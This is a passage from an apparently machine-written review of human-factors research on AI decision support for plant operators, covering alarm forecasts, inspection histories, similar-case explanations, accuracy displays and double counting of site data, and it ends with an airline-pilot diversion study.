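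A box on the operator's screen listed the recommended actions, the detected fault and its possible consequences. Operators could check part of this information on the tank display, which showed the valve's mode and the nitrogen flow. They could not explore the forecast behind an action, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose adding a "what if" display.

The model's first recommendation was not always right. In the second upset, it first diagnosed a failed controller and identified the failed supply only when the conflict persisted ten seconds later. In the third, its first remedy did not work, and it then recommended calling the supervisor.

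### Faster responses, but no fewer failures

In the first two upsets, operators with the AI acted much sooner. The times below are averages, counted from the start of the fault.

| | Group 3 (no AI) | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| First upset: switch the valve to manual | 276 s | 107 s |
| First upset: correct the nitrogen flow | 339 s | 259 s |
| Second upset: switch the valve to manual | 267 s | 63 s |
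| Second upset: switch to the backup supply | 361 s | 155 s |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for correcting the flow (p = 0.07). Part of the gain comes from earlier notice, since the AI could detect a fault before the pressure alarm sounded.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, then analysed how often each group brought the plant through safely, using data from the 87 people who remained after exclusions. They estimated each group's chance of success with a Bayesian network separate from the one in the AI.

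| Estimated chance of success | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First upset | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Second upset | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Third upset | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

The AI made no significant difference to the failure rate in any upset. The first upset was too easy for a difference to show. In the second, the gap between 86% and 91% is about one person in a group of 21. In the third, the estimate is lower with the AI than without it, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.18 for the difference in failures).

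Colouring the alarms by priority was the only change that significantly reduced failures, and only in the third upset (p = 0.034). With so many comparisons, this result is not strong evidence, but it is plausible because the third upset was the one with a flood of alarms.

A second model in the same analysis, a logistic regression, gives a more regular pattern for the third upset, with success rates rising across the groups from 31% to 38%, 43% and 45%. This is weak support for the AI, because the regression treats the group number as a single scale on which each step has the same effect, so it could hardly show a rise followed by a fall.

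The AI did improve the quality of the recovery in the second upset. Group 4 kept the plant in a safer state than Group 3 (p = 0.004) and set the pump's power closer to the middle of the range in the written procedure (p = 0.001). The pump result is less impressive because the AI gave operators a number to enter, and because the researchers replaced six missing values on this measure with zero, which counts as a perfect setting. Group 4 also had better "overall performance" in the first two upsets, but that score is another measure of speed, since it ranks people by how soon they cleared the pressure alarm.

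Even the speed results are hard to interpret for the third upset. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a response time of 788 seconds without the AI and 680 with it, and treat the lower figure as better. In the 2025 analysis, however, Amazu and colleagues define response time for this upset as how long the operator kept the reactor stable, so a longer time is better. If the earlier figures use the same definition, the AI group did slightly worse, although the difference is not significant.

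### Workload and awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared workload and situation awareness in the two groups with on-screen procedures. Operators with the AI reported less frustration (p = 0.02), but their overall workload scores (p = 0.21) and their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly. The questionnaire results therefore do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the AI reduced workload.

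*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) provides better support, based on measurements from 41 of the participants. During the critical alarms, pupils were smaller with the AI, at about 3.3 mm in every upset compared with 3.5 to 3.6 mm without it (p = 0.003). Smaller pupils usually indicate less mental effort, although pupil size also depends on the brightness of what people are looking at. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

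To measure awareness, the researchers asked operators three questions during each upset about what was happening, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower overall. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these operators relied so much on the AI that they did not build up their own understanding. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally.

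But the two groups did not answer the same questions. Operators without the AI had to say which of two alarms they should verify first and why. The corresponding question for the AI group was "What is the AI decision support system about?" According to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, the researchers also questioned the groups at different times, the AI group right after specific actions and the others at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. The lower scores may reflect these differences, so they are poor evidence that the AI reduced awareness.

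Operators also may not have relied on the AI very much. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Several did not notice a suggestion at once, and some turned to the AI only when they lacked time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. This limited use may be one reason the AI did not reduce failures. The study could not measure overreliance because it included no upsets in which the AI's final advice was wrong.

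### Which behaviour predicted success

Control systems already log most of what operators do, so plants could in principle use those logs to detect when someone is struggling. To that end, the 2025 analysis examined which behaviours were associated with success or failure. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by which process upset the operator faced. Three measures of the operators' own actions also helped predict the outcome: how many alarms they acknowledged, how many plant diagrams they opened and how quickly they responded. In the logistic regression, operators who opened more diagrams failed less often (p = 0.008).

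The AI group had its largest advantage in how quickly people switched a system to manual, but the time taken to switch did not help to predict failure. A faster first action therefore does not necessarily mean a better chance of recovery.

The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of the outcomes correctly. The upsets differed so much in difficulty that guessing success in the first two and failure in the third would be right about 82% of the time (calculated from the success rates above). Some of the predictors are also partly results. An upset that gets out of hand sets off more alarms, and in the third upset a long "response time" means that the reactor stayed stable for longer. The analysis used totals for the whole run, so it doesn't show whether figures from the first few minutes can predict the outcome, which a plant would need to know.

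When the researchers added questionnaires to the regression, self-rated awareness became the strongest predictor. Participants rated themselves after the upset, when many could tell how it had gone. The final model did not include scores from the questions asked during the upset, on which the AI group had done worse.

### Knowing which alarm will sound next

An AI can also help operators without diagnosing faults. *Early Warning*, a system for chemical plants, predicts when critical alarms will occur and lists them before they sound. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested it on 61 chemical-engineering students, who had to find faults in a simulated distillation unit (*Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*).

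Each student diagnosed three faults with the forecasts and three without, in random order. The first task in each set was practice, which left 122 diagnoses per condition. Students watched 23 process variables, eight of which had alarms, and chose the root cause from a list whenever they felt ready. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer from the same part of the unit could score 0.5.

| | With forecasts | Without forecasts |
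|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 s | 144 s |
| Median time to diagnosis | 101 s | 126 s |
| Average accuracy score | 0.648 | 0.701 |

Forecasts saved about 20 seconds but did not make diagnoses more accurate. Accuracy was slightly lower, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.174). The speed gain is less certain than its published p-value of 0.033 suggests, because the p-values appear to be one-sided and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

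The forecasts appeared 28 seconds before the alarms on average, so students finished earlier because they started earlier, not because they needed less time to think once they had the information. In one scenario, a failing pump set off a temperature alarm after 24 seconds, and the forecast appeared after 10 seconds. Eight of the 31 students with forecasts opened the graph of that temperature before the alarm sounded.

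Nearly all of the decline in accuracy came from the weakest third of the students, whose score fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with forecasts. The strongest third scored 0.94 with or without forecasts and were about 14 seconds faster with them. Adhitya and colleagues sorted students by their scores in the same experiment, and in a rough test based on the published figures, the weaker students' decline was just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.055). The danger is still plausible, because people who are unsure of the cause may use the extra time to commit to a wrong answer sooner.

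The weaker students made more mistakes with forecasts, even though 89% of their clicks were on variables relevant to the fault, compared with 78% without forecasts. Most participants probably did not notice a problem, since 77% of them rated the forecasts as helpful.

### Where to look and what is wrong

A forecast can direct an operator's attention well and still not improve the diagnosis, as two faults in the distillation unit show. The column's reboiler, which heats the liquid at the bottom, can become fouled or lose its supply of hot oil. Both faults set off the same three alarms in the same order, so predicting those alarms half a minute sooner cannot help the operator choose between them. The operator can tell them apart by checking the flow of hot oil, which drops to zero only when the supply is lost, but that flow has no alarm. The forecast also comes from the plant's own sensors,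 so it adds no independent evidence, whereas a fact about site conditions might.

Knowing where to look can be enough when operators have a written procedure to follow. In the formaldehyde plant, every alarm had its own procedure, so operators who identified the critical alarm also had the steps for dealing with it. Some people in Group 1, whose alarms had no colours, followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm mattered most. This may be why coloured alarms helped in the third upset, even though the colours gave no explanation of the fault. The students at the distillation unit had no such procedures and had to work out the cause themselves.

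The AI in the formaldehyde plant gave operators both earlier notice and a diagnosis, so either could explain why they were faster with it. Earlier notice alone could have helped, since the component displays in the nuclear simulators sped up responses by making automatic actions easier to notice. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group an early message that something is wrong with the tank, and another group the same message with the fault named.

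## Past inspection records and similar past cases

Unlike an alarm forecast, a plant's history can add evidence that today's readings lack, but a "history" panel may show three different things: the inspection record for the same asset, similar cases (such as other pumps with the same vibration pattern and the faults mechanics found in them), and how often the AI's recommendations have proved right.

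An engineer can see trends in inspection records and compare the current case with similar past ones. The AI's track record gives a base rate, the chance that a recommendation is right before anyone looks at the details of the case. However, inspectors who see past records may anchor on the last verdict, adjusting too little from it, or copy an old error. A similar case may differ in the one respect that matters, and the AI's track record may describe a model or a plant that has since changed.

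### A crack measured at three inspections

Suppose a plant measures a crack in a weld once a year and must repair it before it reaches 5.0 mm. Each measurement can be off by up to 0.5 mm in either direction. The figures are invented.

| Inspection | Length | Change since last year | Change since year 1 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.0 mm | | | Acceptable |
| Year 2 | 3.8 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.8 mm | Acceptable, no change |
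| Year 3 | 4.6 mm | 0.8 mm | 1.6 mm | Acceptable, no change |

Suppose a crack in a weld is 4.6 mm long, the limit is 5.0 mm, and past inspections show the crack growing by 0.8 mm a year. At that rate it will pass the limit in about six months and reach 5.4 mm by the next inspection in a year, so the plant should repair it now or at least measure it again soon. An AI that uses only the latest measurement would recommend leaving the weld for another year, because the crack is still under the limit.

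The ratings hide this. Two measurements of the same unchanged crack can differ by as much as 1.0 mm, so the inspector in year 2 could reasonably put 0.8 mm down to measurement error. In year 3 the comparison with the year before gives the same answer, and the inspector copies the rating. Only the comparison with year 1 gives a difference too large for measurement error. A panel that listed the ratings without the lengths would show three reassuring verdicts in a row, and the AI's wrong recommendation would look better supported than it did with no history at all. (If the model already uses the earlier lengths, an engineer who adjusts its output for the trend counts the trend twice.)

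### Eleven years of missed cracks at Palisades

A very similar case occurred at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, without any AI. In November 2018, inspectors found dried boric acid on the lid of the reactor vessel, a sign that coolant had leaked. A crack 36 mm long had gone right through the wall of one of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid. According to an investigation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported in *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1—Integrated Inspection Report 05000255/2019002* (2019), the contractor Framatome had misread the ultrasound signals from this nozzle and two others at every examination since 2007, although the cracks were already detectable that year.

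*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc., No. 99901300/2019-201* (2019) explains how the error lasted so long. Analysts first attributed the signal to weld shrinkage, a distortion that welding leaves in these unusually thin tubes. At each outage, they compared the new data only with data from the previous outage, about 18 months earlier. The change was always slight, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. A Framatome specialist later showed the NRC that the signal's growth would have been obvious in a comparison with data from three outages earlier. The American code for pressure vessels already required comparison with "prior inservice examinations", in the plural, but Framatome's procedure did not make clear how to use the older data.

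The short comparison was one of several causes. Recent training had focused on cracks that start on the outside of a tube, because analysts at another plant had missed one in 2012, but the Palisades cracks started on the inside. The analysts also had far more data per nozzle than usual. The NRC rated the event's safety significance as very low.

Some inspection reports use their layout to show short-term change. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *CUY 480 0647 (SFN 1812831) 2022 Physical Condition Report* (2022), on a highway bridge, uses red text for conditions that are new or have notably changed since the previous inspection. This helps readers find recent changes quickly, but a defect that grows a little between inspections might never be marked in red. A second colour for notable change since the first measurement would be a simple remedy.

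### What earlier findings do to an inspector's judgement

One event cannot show whether earlier findings help or harm overall, and there are few experiments with industrial inspectors. In a report for the NRC, *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, Sanquist and Harrison (2021) found little human-factors research on non-destructive testing and none on the analysis of recorded ultrasound data.

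The closest industrial studies address related questions. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a priori information on process measures*, which used a simulated aircraft cargo bay, lists several earlier studies in which inspectors did better when they knew beforehand what kinds of defect to expect, where and how often. That knowledge doesn't include a verdict on the item being inspected, so inspectors have less to anchor on. *Visual testing* found that experience with the same or comparable components seemed to raise the chance of detecting a defect, while general experience had no decisive influence. A good inspection record might give a newcomer some of that knowledge about the component.

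Someone else's verdict can also make people search less well. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues in Berlin, in which 42 students looked for defects in blurred pictures of circuit boards, using the mouse to sharpen one area at a time. Some of them saw red marks from a robot that had checked the boards first. These students found 3.3 defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Humans Becoming Lazy During Collaboration... The Same Even When Working with Robots*. An inspection record is older than the robot's marks were, but an inspector who sees either one knows that a check has already been done.

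The direct tests come from radiology, which Sanquist and Harrison also turned to. Radiologists compare images and look for change much as ultrasound analysts do, but this is only an analogy, and bodies vary more than welds.

Background information can help. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists read scans of 84 patients without clinical information and again three months later with it. Their accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87%. The least experienced reader, with one year in the job, improved most, from 70% to 86%. False alarms did not become noticeably more common, so the radiologists were not simply reporting more tumours. But the information always came at the second reading, so some of the gain may be due to practice or memory.

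*Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* shows the danger of relying on prior information. Radiologists judged mammograms after receiving prior diagnostic information that was in fact random. Their first estimates of the chance of cancer closely followed the random values, and they reached their final estimates by adjusting the first ones. Whether the patient had cancer made no significant difference to the result. Radiologists do much better than that in ordinary work, so the experiment is stronger evidence that anchoring occurs than of its usual size. Real records are also mostly right, so some reliance on them is sensible.

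Withholding past records would be a poor way to prevent over-reliance on them, because failing to consult them can also lead to errors. Sanquist and Harrison cite a classification of radiologists' errors in which 6% involved too much reliance on an earlier report and 5% a failure to consult earlier studies or reports. A plant cannot tell from these shares which risk is greater, because nobody counted the errors that a record prevented.

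What the panel shows first probably matters more. *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology* cites research by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues in which old images helped radiologists more than old reports did. Old reports can also lead a reader to repeat an earlier mistake. These are reasons to show plant operators past measurements and photographs before past ratings. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* recommends reaching a diagnosis before reading earlier reports, and comparing the new scan with the baseline scan as well as the most recent earlier one. In one case it describes, a radiologist compared a patient's lung nodule only with the previous scan and reported it as unchanged. The whole series showed steady growth, and the nodule was a metastasis.

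Past measurements are safer to show than past verdicts, but they can still anchor new measurements. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* warns that radiologists tend to confirm the previous measurement. In its example, a radiologist measured two liver tumours at nine successive examinations and concluded that the disease was stable, but comparing the second examination directly with the eighth clearly showed progression. An inspector who has just read "3.8 mm" may likewise set the callipers to get about 3.8 mm again. Measuring before opening the record would avoid this with almost no extra work. One of the ultrasound companies whose staff Sanquist and Harrison interviewed goes further by having two analysts read the same data without seeing each other's findings until both have finished. This takes more analyst time, which is short during an outage.

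### Similar cases in an insulin experiment

A new pump has no inspection record, but the plant may have records for similar pumps. Researchers call a display of similar cases an example-based explanation. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020) compared such examples with if-then rules. Healthy volunteers imagined they had diabetes and chose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, with advice from a simulated system.

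The examples came in pairs. If the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was 8 °C, the display might also show that the same advice had been correct yesterday at 7 °C, and that a normal dose had been correct two months ago at 31 °C. The rule version showed the temperatures at which the advice would change. A third group, the black-box condition, saw only the advice.

The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice cases, they had to predict its advice in 30 new situations and name the factor that decided it. Rules helped them name the factor (p < 0.001), but examples did not (p = 0.80), and neither display made them significantly better at predicting the advice. People who saw rules also felt they understood the system better, but this feeling did not correlate with their test results.

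In the second experiment, another 45 people made the decisions themselves. The system was right two times in three. During practice, participants learned whether each decision they made was correct.

| Compared with advice alone | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
| Correct decisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

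Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both displays persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. They counted how often people followed the advice overall, without separating right from wrong advice, but the conclusion probably holds. In a two-way choice, the formulas for accuracy and agreement imply that

change in wrong advice followed = (change in agreement − change in accuracy) / 2

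where all three are shares of all decisions. If agreement rises by 10 points and accuracy by 4, people follow wrong advice in 3 more cases per hundred. The published gains in accuracy were small, so most of the extra agreement must have been of little use.

The examples were unlikely to expose an error. One example in each pair always showed a similar situation in which the system's advice was correct, and participants never saw a similar situation in which it was wrong.

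### Examples that include the AI's mistakes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 participants, mostly people with experience of machine learning, guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what someone's profession was. For each case, the display showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, so participants could see if the AI had got similar cases wrong.

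Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with AI predictions, half of them shown with similar cases and half with feature weights. The AI was right on ten of the 16. The percentages below combine the two tasks and are calculated from the published counts.

| | Alone | Feature weights | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 44% | 21% | 44% |
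| Right overall | 61% | 63% | 71% |

The AI's correct predictions helped people equally whether they saw feature weights or similar cases. But feature weights also led people to accept the AI's wrong predictions, which cancelled nearly all of the gain. Similar cases did not have this effect, and participants who saw them were more accurate than the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time.

This may be because the similar cases sometimes showed that the AI had been wrong before. Participants who saw similar cases made 78 decisions where the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants overruled it 20 times. In the other 55, they overruled it only 14 times. In this sample, the AI had never been wrong about both similar cases when its current prediction was correct. Participants also did better than the 60% to 63% they would have scored by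 copying the answers of the similar cases.

The result is promising, but the study was small, and Chen and colleagues call its quantitative part exploratory. Similar cases worked better than feature weights, but no condition showed the prediction alone, so we don't know whether similar cases would beat a bare prediction. The researchers also chose cases so that the AI was wrong far more often than in normal use, where it was right 81% of the time on income and 75% on professions. In a plant with a better model, operators would rarely see two mistakes side by side.

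Other experiments are less favourable. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) did include a group that saw AI suggestions without explanations, and found that good examples can mislead people into accepting wrong suggestions. It cites Morrison and colleagues, who found that domain experts were more easily misled by plausible examples, and Wang and Yin, who found that feature weights helped people reject errors better than examples did, the reverse of Chen's result. Chen and colleagues point out that such studies used different kinds of example and different tasks. A case that only resembles the current one makes the AI look experienced. An earlier experiment cited in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that examples and feature weights made people follow the AI more often, even when the content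 of these explanations was random.

A plant that wants the version with mistakes needs confirmed outcomes, and maintenance data tend to lack them for equipment the AI judged healthy. If mechanics open every pump that the AI flags, they soon find its false alarms. But they don't open the pumps it clears, so its missed faults enter the database only when a pump fails or a scheduled overhaul reveals them. Until then, the panel will show the AI as more reliable on "healthy" pumps than it is.

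### How often the AI has been right

People are not good at estimating an AI's accuracy for themselves. Participants in both insulin experiments estimated the system's accuracy at the end. In the first, where the system was always right but participants had no feedback, the average estimate was 75.2%. In the second, where it was right 66.7% of the time and participants had seen the results of 18 decisions, the average was 74.8%.

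*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) tested whether it helps to tell people how accurate an AI is. People judged faces with help from an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and they did better when they knew its accuracy than when they had to infer it. But those who knew that the AI was right 90% of the time still scored only 65%. If they were choosing between "real" and "synthetic", they accepted at most 75% of its recommendations. Accepting all of them would have raised their score by 25 percentage points.

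By contrast, the students in the ship-maintenance experiment who saw only a reliability figure accepted nearly every proposal. Perhaps people feel qualified to judge a face but not a service interval. Telling people how accurate a system is does not by itself lead them to rely on it the right amount.

The face experiment also tested false accuracy figures. People agreed more with the AI that was right 90% of the time than with the one that was right 60% of the time, even when the researchers had told them that the better AI was only 60% accurate. They evidently used what they saw as well as what they had read, which offers some protection if a displayed figure is out of date.

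A correct overall accuracy figure can still mislead. At a realistic defect rate, the Siemens algorithm would be right about 98% of the time, yet most of its flags would be false alarms. An inspector deciding whether to scrap a flagged board needs to know how often the flags are right. Accuracy can also vary between types of equipment. An AI that is right on 882 of 900 common pumps and 78 of 100 rare ones has an overall accuracy of 96%, but its accuracy on the rare pumps is only 78%. Neither the face experiment nor the ship experiment broke accuracy down in this way, so they did not test whether doing so helps operators, though it plausibly would.

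Finer categories also leave fewer cases in each. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, some participants learned that the AI had been right in one set out of five, or 20%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 1% to 72%. A rare type of pump may have no more than five confirmed cases, so a panel should print the count, such as "1 of 5", beside the percentage.

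The accuracy figure shown to operators also has to reflect changes in the plant. Suppose an AI was right on 950 of its first 1,000 cases, and then a new sensor cuts its accuracy to 80%. After 50 more cases, its lifetime accuracy would still be about 94%. Its accuracy over the last 50 cases would be close to 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Showing both figures would let an operator notice the drop without assuming the model is broken after every bad week.

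## Weather and other data about conditions on site

Weather can change an AI's accuracy, as a new sensor can. Rain may set off a leak detector when nothing is leaking, and a weather panel beside the alarm can remind the operator of this. But as with the refinery's weather panel, the operator may count the rain twice if the model already accounts for it.

### Counting the rain twice

In an invented example, 5% of checks involve a real fault, whatever the weather, and the alarm sounds for 90% of faults. When there is no fault, it sounds 5% of the time in dry weather and 30% in wet weather.

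| Of 10,000 checks | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that set off the alarm | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms | 475 | 2,850 |
| Chance of a fault after an alarm | 48.6% | 13.6% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds, the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (0.90 / false-alarm rate)

The odds before the alarm are 5 to 95, or 0.053. An alarm multiplies them by 18 in dry weather and by 3 in rain, so rain makes the alarm six times weaker as evidence.

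Now suppose the model already allows for rain and correctly shows 13.6%. The operator sees rain on the panel, remembers that rain causes false alarms, and divides the odds by six again. The odds fall from 0.158 to 0.026, a chance of about 2.6%. That is lower than the 5% before the alarm sounded, so the operator is treating the alarm as evidence against a fault.

If a missed fault costs ten times as much as an inspection, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. The model's estimate is above that threshold, but the operator's is below it, so over 10,000 checks in wet conditions this operator would dismiss all 3,300 alarms, including 450 for real faults.

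Operators need to correct the estimates of a model that has no weather data. If it rains during one check in five, the model's false-alarm rate averages 10%, and it will give every alarm a 32% chance of being real. The operator should lower that to 13.6% in the rain and raise it to 48.6% when it is dry, which is easier to forget. Because the 32% already averages over wet and dry weather, rain should cut the odds only to a third. Even here, the full discount, which cuts the odds to a sixth, is too large, since it gives 7% and would again leave real faults uninspected.

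These sums assume that rain only disturbs the detector, but it can also cause faults, for instance by speeding up corrosion. If rain doubled the chance of a fault to 10% before any alarm, the chance after a wet alarm would be 25%, and the estimate of an operator who thought only of false alarms would be even less accurate.

### Finding out what the model has used

Operators often do not know which facts the model has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes interviews with child-welfare call screeners who were unsure which information their AI had and wanted the interface to help them understand how it fitted with their other sources.

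A list of the model's inputs would partly show which site conditions the model already accounts for. *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022) suggests that feature weights might also help. Neither is fully reliable, because a model without rain gauge data may still infer rain from humidity readings.

Past cases are a better guide. In the example, mechanics would find faults after 14% of the wet alarms and 49% of the dry ones. A model that had used the rain data properly would show figures close to these, while one that had not used it would show 32% after every alarm. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a more general framework for measuring whether a person's decisions contain information that an AI has not used, and vice versa.

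### When shared evidence makes advice harmful

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what double counting does in theory. Let H be what the person knows and A the AI's output, and let v be the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could get from a piece of information by using it perfectly. The benefit of showing the AI's output to the person is then

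benefit = [v(A, H) − v(H)] − penalty

The term in brackets is what the AI adds to what the person already knows, and the penalty is the loss from combining the two badly. More information can lead to worse decisions for someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent, but never for a perfect reasoner, who has no penalty.

The result depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that adds nothing to what the person knows. With little overlap, even a person who counts the shared information twice gains from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes that person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the person with the AI. Amin and colleagues do not model context panels. A panel that repeats the model's inputs would presumably increase the overlap, but it would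 also give the operator some information, so the theory does not settle whether such a panel is harmful.

Radiologists made this mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). Contextual information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. Telling them to trust the AI more would address only the first error and might make the second worse. The paper concludes that, unless people can correct these errors, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

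### People who knew something the algorithm did not

Hemmer and colleagues tested the favourable case, in which people have a useful fact and know that the AI lacks it. They recruited 120 people online, of whom 101 remained after exclusions. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses from the street, city, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and floor area. About half also saw a photograph of each house, which the researchers stressed the AI had not seen. Everyone gave a price, saw the AI's price with a range of uncertainty, and then adjusted the AI's price as well as they could.

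| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person adjusting the AI's price | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

People without photographs had the same facts about each house as the AI, and their adjustments did not significantly improve on its prices. People with photographs beat the AI by about 9% (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that people can improve on a model's output when the screen shows them a fact the model lacks.

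The photograph reduced errors by about $51,000 when people worked alone but by only $12,000 when they had the AI. Some of that difference was unavoidable. A large house on an expensive street tends to look expensive, so the AI's price estimate had already corrected some of the mistakes that the photograph would have. People may also have made too little use of the photograph once they had the AI's estimate to start from.

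Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong examined that second possibility in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Participants forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. This raised their errors by 20% to 61%.

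An invented example shows how a fixed average of an algorithm's prediction and an engineer's guess can be too low for one pipe and too high for another. The algorithm predicts that each of two pipes will lose 0.40 mm of wall this year, correctly accounting for everything it can measure. The engineer knows that one pipe has lost its insulation, which will add 0.20 mm to its loss, but she also tends to guess 0.10 mm too high.

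| Predicted loss | Pipe without insulation | Ordinary pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.40 mm | 0.40 mm |
| Engineer | 0.70 mm | 0.50 mm |
| Average of the two | 0.55 mm | 0.45 mm |
| Algorithm plus what only she knows | 0.60 mm | 0.40 mm |

The last row is correct for both pipes. By averaging, the engineer moves too little where she knows something useful and too much where she doesn't.

In the demand experiments, showing people which features the algorithm used, without revealing how it worked, cut their errors by 25%. Steering them away from averaging, so that they changed the algorithm's number only to account for information it lacked, cut errors by 34%.

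*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacked. Asking for the adjustment led to more accurate predictions, because a complete forecast also includes people's random errors about facts the algorithm already has. The advantage shrinks when people are also inconsistent in judging their private information. For a plant, this would mean asking the engineer how much the missing insulation adds to the prediction, and letting the software calculate the total.

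### The closest tests of a weather display

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw three screens about dust storms, the positions of navigation satellites and the angle of entry. Everyone then studied six charts of the planned descent, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. There were two experiments with 90 participants each, and each participant judged ten landings.

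In the first experiment, the AI was always right. Before people saw its advice, the decisions of those with the extra screens matched the AI's more often than the decisions of those without them (80–95% of the time, against 60–85%), so their own judgement had improved. After seeing the advice, every group agreed with it about 90% of the time, and the screens no longer made a significant difference.

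In the second experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. The screens significantly reduced agreement with wrong advice (p = 0.0006), but people still accepted about two in five wrong recommendations. Ratings of trust in the AI did not change significantly.

This result does not fit a simple rule against showing facts the model has already used. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately matched the screens to the AI's own inputs, and the screens still helped, probably because this AI handled some weather badly. The leak detector in the worked example, by contrast, handled rain correctly. Weather data that the model has used is still worth showing if it identifies conditions in which the model fails.

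The screens may not explain all of the improvement. People who saw them also judged whether the conditions were safe for a landing and then learned the AI's answer, which was always correct. That answer alone could have exposed some of the AI's later mistakes. The experiment also cannot show the effect of the weather screen alone, because no group saw it without the other two, or whether the order mattered, because no group saw the conditions after the recommendation.

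*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) added groups that saw a one-sentence reason for the AI's recommendation. People decided correctly about 70% of the time when they saw neither the data about conditions nor the reason, and about 80% of the time when they saw either or both. The reasons exposed the AI's errors unusually well because, when the AI was wrong, they cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its recommendation.

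The paper also reports that people who saw only the reason moved towards the AI's view slightly more often than people who saw the conditions. That comparison is weak because the published test covers all four groups together, and its p-value (below 0.0001) does not match its F statistic of 3.47, which gives about 0.02. The data on the conditions also came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not assign all 180 people to the four groups at the same time.

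### Airline pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied professionals in a more realistic setting. They asked 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator to choose an alternative airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with runway, weather and operational data. Eight had only the table. The others also saw possible problems highlighted in yellow and red, and received recommendations, hints available throughout the flight, or both.

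The third scenario tested a case in which the system lacked a relevant fact. Hamburg airport had closed, and the system recommended Hanover but did not account for the other diverted flights that would fill it.

| Of 8 pilots in each group | Table only | Recommendations | Continuous hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
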